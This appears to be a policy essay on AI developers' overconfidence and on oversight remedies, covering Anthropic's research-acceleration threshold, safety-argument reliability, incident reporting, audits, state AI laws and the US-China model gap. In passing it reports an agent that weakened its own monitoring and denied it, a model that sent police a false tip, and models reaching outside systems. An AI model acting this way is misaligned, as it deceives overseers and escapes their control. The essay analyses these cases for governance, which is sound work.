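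In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this judgment. Anthropic published a second report in August, when Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

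The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

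METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It used figures from the private report to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

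METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, though it thought they could be improving anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. That range is too wide to say for certain that Anthropic's August statement was false. The stronger complaint is that the company's public statement was firmer than its private analysis supported.

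The evidence is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

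Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported a much higher figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The programmer trial is a reason to doubt such figures, but a twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose an advance used to take equal amounts of staff time and waiting for experiments. If the staff become 12 times faster and the experiments do not, the advance takes 54% as long as before, so the company moves only 1.8 times as fast.

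On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### Error, overconfidence or commercial interest

Developers can be wrong about how much control they have without being overconfident. The misunderstanding that left the cybersecurity tests online was the kind of error that happens in any large organisation. Failing to tell Claude not to submit forms was also an ordinary error, since nobody can list every unwanted action in advance.

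Overconfidence better explains how long the errors lasted. The companies ran cybersecurity tests for months on the assumption that the tests were offline, even though a mistake could harm outsiders. Anthropic also rated chemical and biological risk in writing without knowing that part of its protection was missing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had to revise that rating after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. In both cases, people seem to have taken the absence of bad news as evidence that a safeguard was working. If developers come to treat such incidents as routine, they will repeat the normalisation of deviance at NASA.

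The public wording of the August statement about research speed, by contrast, is not good evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed, because the private version shows they knew the figure might be above two. Commercial interest might explain the wording, since crossing the threshold would have brought costly security duties shortly before the company sold shares. But investors like fast progress, so commercial interest could also have encouraged the company to report a higher figure, and a company that wanted to hide the acceleration would have had little reason to invite METR in. The wording may also reflect the company's view that its estimate was probably too high.

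Two companies found at most a few dozen incidents in an enormous number of agent runs. We would expect some errors at that scale even from careful developers who judged the risk accurately. Nobody has published a company's pre-2026 forecast of how many such incidents would occur, so we cannot tell from the number of incidents whether developers were overconfident. However, the time developers took to find the incidents is some evidence that they were.

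### Two readings of the record

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that developers cannot control superhuman AI. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from how engineers make AI, which is by adjusting billions of numbers until a model performs well instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read from those numbers what the model will aim for in new circumstances.

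A model may learn aims that produce good behaviour in training but different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because sweet food was nourishing, but they now also enjoy artificial sweeteners, which don't nourish them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a much more intelligent system with strange aims would want resources that humans need, and would win any conflict over them. They predict that everyone will die if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods, but they do not claim to know when or how. They want governments to agree to stop the development of such systems.

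Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and that people can and should keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They doubt that superintelligence, as usually described, is a coherent idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI will spread slowly, because a new method has to become a product and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because owners had to redesign their factories. Where mistakes have serious consequences, testing and regulation slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, and that people's work will increasingly consist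 of controlling AI. They also take errors seriously, describing a hospital program for detecting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because its designers had let it use information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Most of what happened in 2026 fits both views. Yudkowsky and Soares expect models to do things nobody intended, and they also expect developers to be able to correct weak models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents, followed by better safeguards. Events that both sides would have predicted should not change anyone's mind much. It is reassuring that Anthropic could switch off its tests on the day it found the problem, but both sides would have predicted that too.

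Some of the evidence fits poorly with two of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They wrote that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, but Anthropic's models reached outside systems during tests and internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting a model to the internet is a kind of deployment. They also thought the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects, but speed matters more if developers need time to find their mistakes. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, and it finished training three new internal models between July and October. At that pace, a company may learn what one model did wrong only after it has built the next.

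Another difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares is that AI systems solved problems in 2026 that had defeated the best mathematicians for generations, and their developers could still turn them off. The documented misbehaviour looks mostly like confusion or excessive determination to finish a task, rather than the pursuit of a strange goal. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their argument is about systems that surpass people at almost everything, including planning and deception, and that control will seem to work until such a system exists. That may be true, but then no amount of success in controlling today's models could count against their theory. Like Perrow's theory of accidents, it has no date by which its predictions must come true.

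The two pairs disagree most about whether developers will get a second chance. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the process that made flying safe, in which people learn from many failures they can survive. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure with superhuman AI will also be the last. The incidents of 2026 were survivable and developers learned from them, which shows that learning from failures can work when people can still switch a system off, but not whether it would work if a system prevented them from doing so.

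## Rules that do not depend on the operator's confidence

An operator who might not survive a first failure cannot learn from accidents and has to rely on an argument that the system is safe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how far to trust such an argument. It discusses the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

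### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

An expert who calculates a one in a million chance of disaster has really calculated the chance of disaster if the argument behind the figure is sound. The argument could rest on a false theory, leave out something important or contain a slip in the arithmetic. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

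The total risk is the average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by how likely each case is.

Suppose a company claims that the risk of disaster is one in a million, but its argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The case without a flaw adds 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under one in a million, to the total risk, and the case with a flaw adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times what the company claimed, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

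| Claimed risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 |

Lowering the claimed risk to one in a billion barely changes the total risk, but making a flaw in the estimate ten times less likely cuts the total by almost 90%. If the claimed risk is already one in ten, the possible flaw hardly matters.

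A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a flaw. One safety analysis for an earlier American collider had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one flaw.

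That collider's safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived billions of years of similar natural collisions. Five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected the calculation and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed.

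Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to estimate that figure. Replacing the 1% in the example with one in a million would bring the total back to about one in a million. The formula is more useful for rejecting absurdly precise reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist defending the collider who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the chance that he had made a mistake.

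Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is already close to zero, an unknown flaw could mean that the true risk is much higher than claimed, but at most slightly lower.

A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's flaws. Physicists argued that any tiny black hole in the collider would evaporate, and also that if black holes did not evaporate, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. In the company's example, two independent arguments would both be flawed only once in 10,000 cases, which would reduce the total risk to about one in 500,000. But if one flaw in ten affected both arguments, the total risk would be about one in 85,000.

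### Training the operator

An operator cannot easily estimate the chance that her own argument is flawed, because she would have corrected any flaw she noticed. She can at least learn to be less sure of herself. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews about twenty biases that could distort decisions about advanced AI, along with possible remedies.

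Training reduces overconfidence a little. In one experiment, people who received feedback on their past errors and an explanation of calibration became less overconfident but were still far from well calibrated. Friedman's two-minute warning to security officials had a similarly small effect. Warnings do nothing for some biases. For example, people's estimates shift towards the first number they hear even when they know this can happen.

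Changing how people work seems to reduce bias more than telling them about their biases. In one study, 58% of people wrongly judged a detailed description more likely than a more general one that included it. Among people who could consult two others, only 17% made this mistake. Roy-Stang and Davies also conclude that people cannot be trusted to cancel their own projects, even when outsiders think those projects are obviously unsafe. Most of their evidence comes from laboratory studies of ordinary people, and they propose many experiments to test whether the same remedies would work on AI developers.

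### Outside inspection

An outside inspector can correct an operator who takes a lack of bad news as proof that a safeguard works. The best evidence comes from ordinary workplaces in California, where the state's safety agency chooses some firms for inspection at random, so they can be compared fairly with firms it did not choose. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, found that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar uninspected ones.

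Inspection works much less well when the company chooses the inspector. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for a random half of the factories. The researchers assigned auditors to those factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

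The danger from an AI model, however, is harder to measure than injuries or smoke. An inspector may also share the operator's assumptions or lack the authority to act. American regulators let the 737 MAX fly even after calculating that it would keep crashing without a fix.

### Confidential incident reports

After the 1974 crash in Virginia, American aviation set up a reporting system that corrects a different error. When each operator treats a near miss as an isolated event, nobody sees the pattern. Crews send their reports to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the regulator that could punish them. The regulator also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations that a crew member reports within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

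Crews send in about 100,000 reports a year, so they evidently trust the promise. It is harder to show that the reports prevent crashes, because after the same crash regulators also ordered airlines to fit a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and that device may account for much of the later improvement. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often.

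AI companies would find this system harder to copy. There are many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so competitors could probably guess which one had sent in a detailed report. Companies may also not notice an incident in time to report it promptly, whereas a crew usually knows when it has nearly hit a mountain. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent the police a false tip.

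### Liability and insurance

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for its own errors. Under workers' compensation, American employers pay for injuries at work, and dangerous firms usually pay higher premiums. The system seems to have saved lives; Moore and Viscusi estimated in 1989 that job deaths would rise by more than a fifth without it. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that traffic deaths rose in states that limited drivers' liability.

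Liability alone does little to correct overconfidence, because a company that thinks an accident is almost impossible will also expect almost never to pay for one. An insurance premium works better because the company pays it before any accident and someone else sets the price. But insurance can also make people careless. Cohen and Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose when more drivers had insurance.

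Liability and insurance are both weakest against the worst disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that takes a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage creates an expected loss of $1 trillion. It can pay at most what it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it has a hundredth of the incentive it should have to avoid the risk. If the disaster caused human extinction, nobody could collect damages at all. Insurers cannot price such risks if they have no record of past disasters. In 1957, the US Congress limited the liability of nuclear reactor owners because private insurers would not cover a major accident.

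### Decisions and forecasts made in advance

Thresholds fixed in advance are meant to prevent the normalisation of deviance. A team decides how it will respond to a warning sign before it has any reason to explain the sign away. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend that leading AI companies make such if-then commitments about dangerous capabilities. They cite evidence that people take large differences in harm more seriously when a decision is still far off.

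Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) pooled 94 tests and found that if-then plans, such as planning to exercise when work ends, help individuals keep resolutions. But companies face pressure from shareholders that individuals don't, and organisations that set their own thresholds can move them, as NASA did when its turbine blades cracked.

Recording a forecast prevents people from misremembering what they expected. Roy-Stang and Davies cite laboratory evidence that people show less hindsight bias when they can reread their earlier reasoning. Scoring the forecasts can also reveal overprecision. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, are among the best-calibrated experts studied.

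No one can learn this way from scored forecasts of human extinction. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk estimate against smaller, more frequent accidents. For example, an AI company could forecast how many times a year its agents will enter an outside computer system without permission. If it expected three cases and found eight, its estimate would be doubtful, because the Poisson formula gives only about a 1% chance of eight or more. The company would have to search equally hard every year, because otherwise it could improve its score by searching less.

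In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007 for groups that think only about how a plan will succeed and make doubters reluctant to speak. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested it in 2010 on people judging a plan for a flu epidemic, and it lowered their confidence more than listing the plan's drawbacks did. This is weak evidence that the method helps, since lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A premortem also cannot reveal a cause of failure that nobody present can imagine, such as the lithium-7 reaction at Castle Bravo.

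Ord and colleagues recommend a more demanding version, in which a "blue" team estimates the risk, a "red" team tries to prove the danger is real, and the two repeatedly criticise each other's work.

### State laws on frontier developers

Three American states have turned some of these remedies into law. California's SB 53 (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois act's main duties begin a year later. All three laws put the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

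These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The plan must describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, but the state does not set them. The developer must follow its published plan, but it can change the plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

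California and Illinois also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer whose overconfidence is sincere and reasonable does not violate this ban.

California and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" narrowly, counting a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. New York's definition is also narrow, judging by the passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Medicare breach and the false police tip hurt nobody, so developers would probably not have had to report them. The OpenAI agent that weakened its own monitoring and then denied it comes closer to being reportable, because the laws cover models that deceive their developers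 to escape control. But such deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer has to make that judgement before anyone else hears of the incident.

The deadlines also depend on when the developer notices an incident. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident, and Illinois gives them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe one occurred. A company that takes ten weeks to notice an incident and reports it the next day meets both deadlines. Also requiring companies to test how quickly their monitors detect planted incidents would deal with this weakness.

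California keeps the reports confidential and will publish an anonymous summary once a year. This protects companies, as the aviation system protects crews. But pilots can read detailed accounts of other crews' mistakes, while developers may learn little from a summary that combines all the incidents.

### Who audits the developers

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state requires such an audit. The auditor is allowed to see unredacted documents, and cannot have a financial interest in the company or receive a fee that depends on the result. A developer that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

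The Illinois audit has two weaknesses. The developer chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is safe. The auditor also checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own published plan, but not whether the plan's thresholds are low enough, so a company that follows a reckless plan could still pass.

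Lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which wanted to give the new profession of AI auditor time to grow. New York's legislators removed a similar requirement before passing the RAISE Act (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Instead, New York has a new state office to oversee large developers, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their safety plans. The developers do not choose these reviewers, which is an advantage over Illinois, but reading a plan is a much weaker check than inspecting a company. Large developers must also send the state a quarterly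 summary of the risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but they write those summaries themselves.

In September 2026, California adopted two laws on AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one of the sponsors as saying that the industry could not "grade its own homework". The laws bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or doing audits where a business interest would impair their objectivity. Audits remain optional, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that having one can reduce a company's legal liability. This gives companies a reason to hire an auditor but weakens the incentive to prevent harm that liability provides, so it will be worthwhile only if the audits are strict.

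Days later the governor, Gavin Newsom, asked experts to consider stronger measures. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists auditors stationed inside the companies, an emergency shutoff that outsiders would regularly test, and a wider definition of a safety incident. The new definition would include losses of control such as an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If California adopts these proposals, they would remove several of the judgements that SB 53 leaves to developers.

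### The White House accord and Anthropic's threshold

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to receive the reports. On paper, the accord covers more than SB 53 because it includes an audit. It also calls for companies to stop their models from entering computer systems in unintended ways, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

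The accord is voluntary, however. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no common testing method. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

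In December the White House announced that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may therefore have no agreed standard to apply for the first month. The companies have promised to meet regularly and develop standards together, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

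Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, a doubling of the company's pace, is the clearest example of a commitment made in advance. The commitment held in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold even though the declaration brought security duties. An expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, so the company does not have to wait for proof that the danger has arrived.

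But Anthropic wrote the threshold, measures its own progress and can change the policy. METR's estimate of the acceleration was also so uncertain that an honest analyst could have put the company on either side of the threshold. A better rule would specify in advance what happens when the plausible range includes the threshold. For instance, the duties could begin once an outside evaluator puts the chance that the company has crossed it above 20%.

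| Rule | Who decides what counts as dangerous | Who checks | What still rests on the developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | State officials, from the developer's documents and reports | Thresholds, use of outside testers, whether an incident counts |
| RAISE Act | The developer | A state office and a university centre | Thresholds, whether an incident counts |
| SB 315 | The developer | An auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | Thresholds, choice of auditor, whether an incident counts |
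| White House accord | The companies | An auditor each company hires, and its own board | Standards, choice of auditor, whether to comply at all |
| Anthropic's threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR reviewing by invitation | Measurement, forecasts, changes to the rule |

### The cost of overrating a danger

Rules can also come from too much fear. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its nuclear reactors, and coal and gas plants replaced much of their electricity. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Like any other safety argument, the case for closing the reactors could be flawed.

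Critics of the formula have made a similar complaint. They say that if no argument is ever certain, one could forbid people to drop a pencil in case it destroys the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The risks of AI do not cancel out so neatly. Delaying a model might prevent an accident, but it might also delay a medical treatment, so somebody has to estimate both effects.

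If AI turns out to be less dangerous than lawmakers feared, requiring incident reports and scored forecasts will have done little harm. A long ban on new models would have done a great deal of harm, so lawmakers would need much stronger evidence to justify it.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Overrating a rival can be as harmful as overrating a technology. Fear of a missile gap pushed the United States to build more missiles against a Soviet force that barely existed. A similar fear about China could lead AI companies to skip tests. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that a race would also make developers overrate their control, since the illusion of control appears to be worse under stress and competition. The stated aim of the White House's new AI task force is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World".

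Estimates of Chinese AI are much better than the missile estimates of 1960 because anyone can download and test many of China's best models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers stronger models that leading American companies have not released, so the true American lead may be longer.

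Measuring a lag in months can also mislead when progress speeds up. If American models now improve twice as fast as they did a year ago, a three-month lag is as much progress as a six-month lag was then.

American and Chinese officials disagree about why the gap is so small. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

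Whether Chinese companies can advance without copying American models affects how much time American companies have for safety work. Suppose a new rule delayed every American release by three months. If Chinese companies can advance at the same speed on their own, the delay would use up the whole American lead, according to Raschka's figure. If they depend mainly on copying American models, they would slow down too, and most of the lead would remain. Requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours would not shorten the lead in either case.

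American officials who want tighter controls have reason to stress copying, and Chinese companies have reason to play it down. American intelligence reports in the 1930s wrongly attributed Japan's progress in aircraft to copying. Distillation may be widespread without being the main source of Chinese progress.

New restrictions on chips offer a partial test. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American licence for advanced chips in data centres, including those abroad, that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Officials on both sides of the argument could record now how far behind they expect Chinese models to be at the end of 2027, with a range, and how much of any change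 they would attribute to chips and how much to distillation.
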